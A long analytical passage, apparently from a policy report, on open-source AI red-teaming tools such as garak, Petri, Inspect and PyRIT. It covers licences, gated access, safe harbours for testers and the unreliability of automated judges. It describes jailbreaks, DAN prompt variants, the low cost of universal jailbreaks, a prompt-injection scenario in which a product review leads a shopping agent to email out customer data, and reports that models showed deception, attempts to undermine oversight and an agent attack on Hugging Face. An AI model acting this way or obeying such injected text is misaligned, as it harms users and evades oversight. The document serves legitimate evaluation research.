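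Restrictions may also influence users in less formal ways. According to its PyPI page, anyone who installs the penetration-testing tool *pentest-ai* accepts a use policy limited to authorised testing. An employee who reads that and then scans another firm's network can hardly claim not to have known they needed permission. Such notices could gradually make asking for permission a habit, though this effect would be hard to measure.

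Licence terms are most useful against harmful uses that are legal. Unauthorised hacking is already a crime in most countries, so a licence that forbids it adds little. But OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, applies whatever written policy its user supplies, so a company could use it to remove fraud from a forum or to remove criticism of a government. Where the law permits political censorship, a licence may be the only rule against it, and a large company might obey that rule.

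A steward therefore has to consider who is likely to misuse the tool. People who would misuse an attack framework like ARTEX mostly ignore licences, so a use restriction would hinder lawful testers more than it would deter misuse. A short, precise list of banned uses could do some good for a guard model that companies build into products.

### Safeguards that do not depend on a licence

Stewards can also withhold some tests, share the tool only with people they have vetted, or run the capable part on their own servers. An attacker can ignore a licence but has to defeat each of these measures.

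| Safeguard | How an attacker might get round it | Cost to lawful testers |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding dangerous tests | Write similar tests or obtain a leaked copy | They can't run or inspect those tests |
| Vetting users | Pose as a legitimate firm or get a copy from an approved user | Delays, and refusals for small or unknown groups |
| Keeping the capable part on a server | Steal or buy access to an approved account | They depend on the provider, which may see their data |

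Withholding tests makes sense when the test content is the dangerous part. A steward can publish a harness, describe what each test measures and keep back a few prompts that reliably produce serious harm. This would achieve little for the well-known jailbreak prompts in garak, which anyone can find online. It matters more for an undisclosed prompt that draws weapons instructions from a model with many downloaded copies, because nobody can repair all of those copies. (Stewards also withhold tests so that developers can't train models on them.)

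Some tools are dangerous because of what the software itself can do. ARTEX is useful to criminals because it automates an attack, and it could still do so without a list of known weaknesses. Petri is an intermediate case, because a competent user could write new seed instructions to replace any that its steward withheld.

Vetting lets a steward share dangerous tests with selected people. Microsoft and Thorn already do this with their child-safety tools and data. The checks take staff time, and they favour established institutions over independent researchers. If an approved user leaks a downloadable tool, vetting no longer protects it.

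How much coverage is lost depends on how much of the tool the steward limits to users who pass the check. In the earlier grid of 20 models and 12 kinds of failure, suppose open users would test all 20 models while approved testers would reach only 8.

| What requires approval | Cells that testers can fill | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 × 12 = 240 | 100% |
| The 2 most dangerous kinds of test | (20 × 10) + (8 × 2) = 216 | 90% |
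| The whole tool | 8 × 12 = 96 | 40% |

A narrow restriction removes a tenth of the grid here, and a broad one removes more than half. But the cells missing in the narrow case are all for the most dangerous failures, so the loss is more serious than it sounds. A steward could reduce it by running those tests on the other 12 models itself.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published the code of a command-line program that looks for security flaws in software, checks them and suggests repairs. The company kept the scanner behind it, the capable part of the tool, in a limited trial for approved customers. The program's open licence lets anyone read and change its code but doesn't give them access to the scanner.

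Attackers could also use a scanner that helps programmers find flaws, so restricting access may reduce misuse, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for the restriction. Companies often limit access to new products while they test them, and Constantin presents the release as a challenge to Anthropic's rival product, Claude Security. Because restricting access can serve both safety and commercial purposes, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a refusal was justified.

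Hosting a tool on a server lets the provider watch for suspicious use, suspend an account within minutes and improve safeguards for everyone at once, powers that no licence provides. If Autumn-27 had kept the central part of ARTEX on a server, switching it off in October would have disabled every installation that depended on it.

Attackers can still steal access. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to collect stolen credentials for AI models, then using the stolen accounts for the computing needed to find more. The NCSC named illegal resellers of model access as one reason for the low cost of attacks. A provider can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, but it can't assume that everyone who logs in is the customer it approved.

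Access restrictions can also block defenders in an emergency, as happened with closed AI tools during the July intrusion at Hugging Face. A provider that limits a security tool to approved users therefore needs a way to approve a genuine victim within hours, or the victim will have to rely on open tools.

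## Has wider use of open tools brought more models under test?

Anyone can run an unrestricted tool such as garak, but its users widen coverage only if they test a model or model version that nobody had already tested for the same failures. Open-source licences don't require users to report which models they test, so the evidence comes from a few named users, a large survey of published tests, and organisations that test many models themselves.

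### Who runs Petri and Inspect

Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seed instructions on 14 models, which would have produced 1,554 conversations if it used each instruction once per model. The tests drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. The run shows that automation lets one team test many models quickly, but it took place before the public could download the tool, so it isn't evidence that the open licence helped.

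The licence could have mattered more afterwards, but Anthropic names only one outside user of Petri, the UK AI Security Institute, and doesn't list the models the institute tested. It had already used a pre-release version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it first got access by working with Anthropic, not through the public licence. Anthropic's own tests add each new Claude model to the coverage grid, but the company had used similar auditing agents on Claude 4 before Petri's release and would presumably have kept testing its own models anyway.

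The same is mostly true of Inspect. Apollo Research already had its own framework when it switched, so Inspect saved it engineering work but did not necessarily lead it to test a new model. Apollo may have had time for more tests as a result, but confirming that would require counting the models it tested before and after the switch. The best-known users of both tools also concentrate on models from the leading developers, which several other groups test too.

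### Which models outsiders choose

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers report about their models with what other people publish later. They listed official model releases from transparency indexes, Hugging Face, a popular leaderboard and similar sources, and examined 186 reports that developers had issued at release. They also collected 248 later sources, of which outsiders wrote 211. Developers wrote 17 about only their own models and 20 about their own models alongside competitors'.

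The team looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. A report with no evaluation scored 0, and a vague statement that the developer checks for a problem scored 1. Concrete results with little explanation of the method scored 2, and a report with enough detail to understand and interpret the test scored 3.

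Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The gap remained in all seven categories in a statistical model that allowed for differences between providers, countries and regions. Among the better-known developers, scores ranged from 1.30 for Google to 0.29 for Z.ai. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Third parties rarely covered these conditions either, because they depend on developers for the facts.

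Some developers had begun to disclose less about their tests. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. In one of ten interviews, a developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly reflects how the team found its sources. A developer's report scored zero for every category it left out. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations in each category, and a paper about bias can't also have scored zero in the other six, because the average could not then have reached 2.64. The comparison is therefore good evidence that outsiders describe their tests more fully, but weaker evidence that they test for more kinds of harm.

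Neither average measures model coverage, because a detailed report may be about a model that fifty other groups have tested. The more useful finding is that outsiders published more evaluations of American models than of any other country's, with Chinese models second. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' popularity. Their search favoured well-known models, which may exaggerate the pattern, but they judged it still clear after allowing for this.

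The survey can't show whether open tools made the clustering better or worse. Its dataset records each model's name, size, version and provider, and the source and year of the evaluation, but not the harness. The team also left out cooperative tests by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which include some of the best-known users of Inspect, because these tests deal with subjects such as biological weapons. The team checked whether reports described a test but did not judge whether the test was sound.

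Each new user adds less coverage when users cluster on the same models. Suppose there are 20 models, four of them popular, and each tester picks one model at random. In one case, testers choose evenly among all 20. In the other, 80% of choices fall on the popular four.

| Testers | Models tested on average, even choices | Models tested on average, clustered choices |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
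| 150 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Wider adoption still helps when many testers choose the same models, but here ten times as many testers cover fewer than three times as many models. A single organisation working from a list could cover all 20 models in 20 runs. A free harness also lowers the cost of testing equally for popular and obscure models, so it gives testers no new reason to choose an obscure one.

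### Permission to test

An open licence on a harness doesn't override a model provider's terms. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the research outsiders needed to do to find flaws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The companies had aimed these rules at malicious users, but could also use them to suspend researchers' accounts.

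The terms were still restrictive in 2026. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the terms of nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that only three, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, clearly permitted outside benchmarking. Cohere banned it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which they could apply to benchmarking.

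That count of six restrictive companies probably overstates the obstacle for a university, which is unlikely to build a competing model. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but OpenAI is a direct rival. A start-up that sells AI products and wants to publish a comparison faces a greater risk than a university does.

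In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the proposal to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), arguing that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

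*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) supported a safe harbour like the protection that computer security researchers already have. It also gave a good reason to expect wide adoption to matter, which is that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than developers employ or contract, and they come from more varied backgrounds. If so, lack of permission may limit model coverage more than lack of software does.

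HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, on 20 January. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report the tester, even for getting round technical protections. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions, though the exemption should remove most of the grounds for them.

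Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. Opting in doesn't add any systems to the list that people may test, and the safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank can authorise tests of its chatbot, but the model's developer hasn't agreed to anything. A researcher comparing models from 20 developers would need a separate safe harbour from each one.

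CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had adopted the framework at its launch, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network by application, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

By August 2026 those two companies were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). For jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and get consent before disclosing anything. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks was more open. Anyone could report one without a confidentiality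 agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in the argument, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models. But the programmes' published rules support most of what they say.

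Open software can help people report flaws in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a free tool for this purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that the tool sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Developers still decide whether to respond. Most comparisons also require permission to run a harness on a model and publish every score, which a route for reporting jailbreaks does not provide.

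### Access, money and a reason to publish

Permission is of little use to testers without enough access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outsiders can only send a model requests and read its answers, and that developers decide who gets more access. Some evaluators can test a model before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. They also struggle with low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change during a test.

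Request limits alone can prevent a large test. A scan that sends 10,000 prompts and collects five answers to each makes 50,000 requests. That takes a little over eight hours at 100 requests a minute, but more than 17 days at two a minute, which could use up most of the time before a release.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists the risk of leaks, the chance that evaluators who work for several companies will carry knowledge between them, and the staff time each evaluation takes. It suggests technical controls on access and common procedures to reduce negotiation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that developers could already give outsiders deeper access securely than they do in practice.

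Some AI developers have begun to give chosen partners access for testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

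The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

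These arrangements allow more thorough tests, but of few models and by few testers. *FLARE-AI* calls contracted evaluators "second-party" to distinguish them from people who test without the developer's involvement. Inspect could gain many new users without any of them being invited to run these tests.

Open tools should make more of a difference for models that people can download, because testers can run them on their own machines without a provider's account. Many such models come from companies that publish little about their own testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on how they assess risk, including their use of outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F. All four companies with an F have released downloadable models, which anyone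 with a harness and enough computing power could test.

Computing power can be a large expense. METR estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used about $400,000 of free credits for model access to examine how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An ordinary scan costs far less, but few independent groups could afford an investigation of that kind, and those that accept credits from a developer depend to some extent on the company they are testing.

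Donations can create a similar dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and 6% from OpenAI employees'. It took no money directly from developers that year, and it gives funders no editorial control. Transluce is unusually open about its funding, but readers still have to decide how much the donors' connections matter.

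Testers also need skill. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share the aims of its training. A beginner can install Petri in minutes but may wrongly conclude that a model is safe because the test found no problems.

Many testers also have no reason to publish their results. A company that finds failures when it scans its own chatbot would usually rather fix them quietly. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad", and a failed safety scan is at least as embarrassing. Free tools may therefore have led companies to test many private applications without any public record. This is the most plausible way adoption could have greatly increased model coverage, but outsiders can't check it.

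### Results that go out of date

Even a published result may describe a model that is no longer in use. Developers can retrain a model, change its standing instructions or replace its safety filters while keeping the same public name. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change of this kind a silent update. They read the nine companies' documentation and tried to match each company's latest safety report to the model customers were using.

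| What outsiders could find | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Instructions for requesting one fixed version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the model in use is the one in the report | 0 |

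Only Anthropic named the exact version, and only partly, because some of its results came from internal versions it never released. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

Model names that don't identify a specific release are a particular problem for anyone who tests a model once. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A single scan during that time covered only one of the ten releases, though a table of results might list the model as tested.

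Two services can also offer different systems under one name. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't use by default. Together AI and Groq both run OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Lower precision saves computing power but can change the model's answers. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

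These findings cover only public documents. One person scored the companies and a co-author checked the evidence. A missing link doesn't mean that a company tested the wrong model, and the study did not measure how often silent updates happen. The study does show that companies could do better. Replicate, a hosting service, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so testers can later confirm that they are running the same one.

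An open harness makes repeated testing easier, because testers can save their settings and rerun the same scan. Monthly scans of "deepseek-chat" would probably have tested most of its ten releases, which came about two months apart on average. But that schedule would have required 19 scans over the period, while a tester who knew the release dates would have needed only ten.

### One organisation, many models

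Organisations that test many models themselves can cover neglected ones without waiting for users to choose them. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts and published the comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July 2026. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into new attacks. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cyberattacks.

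For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for FAR.AI to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI also jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000. Each model faced the same attacks, so differences between testers can't explain the differences between the models.

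Results from scattered users are much harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single method that covered several aspects of safety and that testers had applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations used different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. Two groups using the same open harness could publish figures that differ ninefold just because they made different numbers of attempts. A jailbreak that works 1.4% of the time has about a 13% chance of working at least once in ten tries, assuming the attempts are independent.

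The security company Gray Swan runs a much larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models and 17 sets of tests by early December 2026. It had tested 54 models for resistance to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, but only 20 for cheating on ordinary tasks. If these models are all included in the 78, the chemical and biological weapons tests cover 69% of the total and the cheating test covers 26%. A central tester can therefore also leave many models without results on some tests, though the gaps are easier to see in one table than across hundreds of separate papers.

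Neither organisation has made its tests fully open. FAR.AI has published its standard and a technical report that includes excerpts from real jailbreaks, but it held some attacks back. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of models' training data. It publishes its charts and their data under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, so people can analyse the results but can't rerun the tests.

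| Comparison | Models | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Petri's first run, October 2025 | 14 | The tool and its seed instructions |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026 | 4 | The standard and a technical report, without some of the attacks |
| Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 78, with fewer in each test | The charts and their data, without the test items |

Broad coverage of leading models requires neither wide adoption of an open tool nor secret tests. Gray Swan covered the most models, and its tests were private. Petri's first run covered 14 models, using instructions that anyone could then inspect and repeat.

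Gray Swan runs public competitions that offer prizes for breaking AI models. It chooses the models and hides their names, so a model doesn't need to be popular to attract testers. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and the competitions have covered 147 models since September 2024.

Gray Swan had already been using these competitions to compare how easily models break for almost two years when Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost no effort had gone into measuring whether models' safeguards work. FAR.AI's estimates of attackers' costs are still a useful addition to those comparisons.

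Central testing can also miss models, because the organisation that pays for the tests chooses which models to include. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both concentrate on leading developers, as do most of the outside evaluators that developers invite in. The two organisations may never test a small model built for one country's hospitals or schools. Its most likely testers are local universities, customers and regulators, who would need to run the tests themselves. Without a free harness, the model could go untested.

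## Does wide use of the same tools uncover more kinds of failure?

A university that uses a free harness to test a local hospital's model can find only the kinds of failure the harness tests for. More users help if some add tests for failures nobody was checking for, or notice that an existing test gives wrong answers. But if everyone relies on one tool, they may all miss the same flaw.

### What users contribute

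Someone who finds a new way to break a model can turn it into a test and offer it to a tool's maintainers. Once they add it, other users can run it on their own models without working out the attack themselves. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), for example, describes running the same 35 garak probes on six models. A common format also makes tests easier to share, which Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives as one reason for switching.

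OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) claims that contributors from many organisations made Inspect's evaluations "more comprehensive and reliable than those created in isolation". That may be true, but a case study of one platform can't show what the institute would have built alone.

The collections have grown. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025. By May 2026 it had more than 120, containing over 200 tasks. NVIDIA listed 20 groups of garak probes in December 2024, one of which only sent an empty prompt. A year later, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) lists 33 groups, most with one to five probes each.

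Some of the probes added to garak test for new kinds of failure. NVIDIA now lists probes for agents, images and audio, none of which appeared in the 2024 list. But additional probes don't always cover a new kind of failure. For example, versions 6.0 to 11.0 of the DAN prompt are separate templates for much the same trick.

It is hard to tell how much of this work came from outsiders. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, a page of project statistics, counts 99 contributors without separating NVIDIA's staff from everyone else. Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests* lists about three months of proposals from 2025 with account names but not employers. The proposals include a jailbreak collection, an attack that repeats a token many times, and detectors for code written in Dart and Perl.

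The same list shows users and maintainers correcting tests. In one bug report, garak's founder pointed out a probe that was meant to phrase harmful requests in the future tense but used the past tense, so anyone who had run it had results for the wrong test.

Outside work on Inspect is easier to see, and some of it depended on grants. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes a developer whose 56 accepted changes included 28 in Inspect and 25 in Inspect Evals. The developer planned two months of work but spent seven. Most of the effort went into features and bug fixes for the harness, which help people run tests but don't add tests for new kinds of failure. Even so, this is far more outside help than Nessus's founder said he received with his engine.

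Most new tests in Inspect Evals also began elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten, each lasting five weeks, to convert evaluations from published papers to run on Inspect. Volunteers checked each other's work in pairs and compared their scores with the published ones. Differences of more than 5% had to be investigated, and were fairly common because papers often omit settings such as the exact model version. To save money, volunteers often checked only a random sample of the questions.

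Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to evaluations from major AI companies, credible academic groups and established safety organisations. It generally excludes an individual's own tests if nobody else has published or adopted them. This is a sensible way to protect quality, but it means that new additions usually make it easier to test for failures that are already known.

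*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar criticism of garak. It says community contributions add examples of known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, but discovering new categories of risk takes qualified experts. It gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders, although NVIDIA had cited garak as part of its safety work. The distinction is useful, but experts who discover a new risk still need a way to get others to test for it, and garak provides one.

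Microsoft's argument for PyRIT depends less on contributions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits the tool with moving the company's red team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support, which lets testers try more attacks. Microsoft hoped other organisations would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, which they could do without contributing tests.

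A project can also receive more contributions than its maintainers can check. Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026 because maintaining quality in a single package "was not sustainable", according to its *About the Register*. Contributors now keep their evaluations in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them. The four requirements for listing an evaluation are technical, such as using Inspect and fixing the versions of any outside files. Most quality checks are now meant to inform users instead of blocking a submission.

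This change may help cover more kinds of failure, even if it lowers the average quality of tests. An unusual test by an unknown researcher can now be listed beside established ones, though the old rules would probably have excluded it. But users have to judge for themselves whether a test works, and each new listing is weaker evidence that anyone can reliably detect the failure it names.

### Four scanners, partly different attacks

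*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu, 2024) compares four open-source scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval) by running them on the same models (Llama 3, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small). The researchers used about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than 1,000 of the answers by hand.

The tools had around 35 types of attack between them, which only partly overlapped. The researchers sorted the attacks into five broad categories to compare them.

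| Kind of attack | garak prompts | PyRIT prompts | Giskard prompts | CyberSecEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 310 | 90 | 251 |
| Drawing out biased or harmful text | 2,852 | – | 100 | – |
| Requesting harmful or insecure code | 252 | – | – | 757 |
| Strings computed from a model's internal gradients | 41 | – | – | – |
| Conversations over several messages | – | 20 | – | – |

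Garak covered four of the five categories, more than any other tool, but it did not test long conversations, which PyRIT did. Adding Giskard or CyberSecEval to garak would not have covered any new categories.

Two tools in the same row of the coverage grid can give very different results. On GPT-4o, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 55% of the time and CyberSecEval's 49%, compared with 9% for PyRIT's and 8% for Giskard's. A filled "jailbreaks" cell is therefore much more informative if the tester used strong attacks.

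Each tool's own judge produced those success rates, and the judges made many mistakes when checked against the hand-labelled answers. Garak's judge did worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's judge, a language model, was the most reliable of the four.

Some of the mistakes came from simple rules. One judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, when the model had offered to make "unethical content". A garak detector looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the answer left out the colon. Language models used as judges made different mistakes. One counted an answer as a refusal even though the target refused and then gave the information the attacker wanted.

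### Have the judges improved?

Two years later, garak's default judges still made many mistakes. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three newer models and collected about 23,000 answers. They scored each answer twice, once with garak's default judge for that attack and once with the language model Grok 4.1. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the scores came from the judges.

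Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To estimate which was right, the team used GPT-5.2 as a reference, which had agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's judges matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%.

The largest gap was in the "misleading" category, which tests whether a model will support false claims. Garak's default judge matched the reference on only 2% of the answers there. According to *Uncovering Competency Gaps*, the category had only one probe. A tester could have counted false claims as covered after running that one probe with a judge that was almost always wrong.

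Garak's default judge, which uses simple rules, beat Grok in four categories, including the test for whether a model repeats its training data, where it scored 88% against Grok's 79%. The team got the best overall result, 89.9%, by replacing 17 of the 22 default judges and keeping the rest. The first few replacements raised accuracy to about 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

These figures don't show whether garak's judges got better or worse after 2024, because the earlier 37% was the worst error rate the team found, while the later 72% is an average over disputed categories. One benefit of garak's open code is that Fujitsu's researchers could swap its judges and measure the difference without asking NVIDIA.

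Garak's developers now also measure how accurately its detectors identify failures. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they run detectors on labelled answers and publish two main figures: the share of flagged answers that are real failures, and the share of real failures that the detector flags. A sample record dated January 2026 covers 38 detectors, but others have no score yet.

Garak's *Reporting* explains that the margin of error around a failure rate allows for the detector's known mistakes. If nobody has measured the detector, the calculation treats it as perfect, so a user may see a narrow margin of error beside a result from an inaccurate detector.

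Other judges have similar problems. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight of them on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models to attacks that used computer-optimised strings of characters. Human labellers counted 48 successful attacks. All eight judges agreed that 918 attacks failed and 10 succeeded, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes counted by the human labellers.

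| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other answers wrongly counted | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | – | – | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation model came within about one percentage point of the human success rate, but 45 of the 58 answers it flagged were not successes. Comparing only the final percentages would miss these errors, and a developer who studied the flagged answers to fix the model would mostly be looking at the wrong ones.

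### When everyone misses the same flaw

Suppose three tools each have a 0.6 chance of catching a particular flaw. If three testers each use a different tool, and the tools' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.4³ = 0.064, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.936. If the testers all use the same tool, and its misses come from a blind spot such as a faulty judge, they either all catch the flaw or all miss it, so their combined chance of catching it stays at 0.6.

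Real tools probably fall between these cases. If the three tools share a blind spot half the time and miss independently the other half, the chance that they all miss a flaw is (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.064) = 0.232. The chance that at least one catches it is 0.768, so the two extra tools help half as much as they would if all misses were independent.

Abbas and colleagues, who maintained Inspect Evals, warned that central collections could create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important abilities, and could spread errors to everyone who uses them. A shared tool also makes errors easier to fix, because a single correction reaches all its users with the next update, but only once somebody has noticed the error.

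*GreyZone* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much tools overlap. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and the red-teaming service Dreadnode against ten applications built around AI agents. Each tool made three attempts at each of 46 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker posts a product review in an online shop to try to make a customer's shopping agent email them the customer's data. A separate program then checks the outgoing emails, so the result doesn't depend on the tool's own judge.

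PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded in 15 scenarios, Promptfoo in 14 and DeepTeam in 12. The four tools succeeded in only 18 different scenarios overall, and all four succeeded in 12 of those. If their misses had been independent, they would have succeeded in about 35 different scenarios overall, and all four would have succeeded in the same scenario fewer than one time on average.

| Tools used | Scenarios in which at least one tool succeeded |
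|---|---|
| PyRIT | 15 |
| PyRIT and Dreadnode | 17 |
| PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo | 18 |
| All four | 18 |

Shared blind spots may not explain all of this overlap. No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios that involved banking, smart homes or the management of computer clusters. The agents in those scenarios may have had weaknesses that every tool missed, or they may have been secure. If the 18 scenarios in which some tool succeeded were the only breakable ones, each tool found at least two thirds of the flaws.

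Zhou and colleagues also used GPT models to write the attacks for all four tools, because some newer models may refuse to write them. A trick that no GPT model produces would be missing from every tool in the comparison. Testers who connect several tools to the same attacking model may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Repeating a test with one tool helped about as much as adding other tools. PyRIT succeeded in an average of 11.7 scenarios per attempt, and in 15 over its three attempts. Running the other three tools three times each added three more scenarios. Some misses were therefore due to chance, and a second user of the same tool could find a flaw that the first had missed. The example in which three users stay at 0.6 is a worst case, but repetition can't help with a failure that the tool never tests for.

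Judges seem to share mistakes as well. Erez and colleagues took the majority verdict of three language models, which individually matched the reference 85%, 82% and 89% of the time. If the three had made independent mistakes, the majority would have matched the reference about 94% of the time. It matched 88% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge. Part of the shortfall may come from the reference model, because whenever it was wrong, all three judges would have been marked wrong for a correct verdict.

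### How public tests lose their value

Even a test that reliably catches a flaw may stop doing so after it is published. Attack prompts can enter the data that developers use to train new models, and the models can learn to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse similar ones. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools* (February 2025), a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, judged that most models had already learned to resist the standard DAN prompts, although variants could still work. It also called garak's datasets "slightly outdated". A model that passed garak's DAN probes at that time could easily have failed a reworded version.

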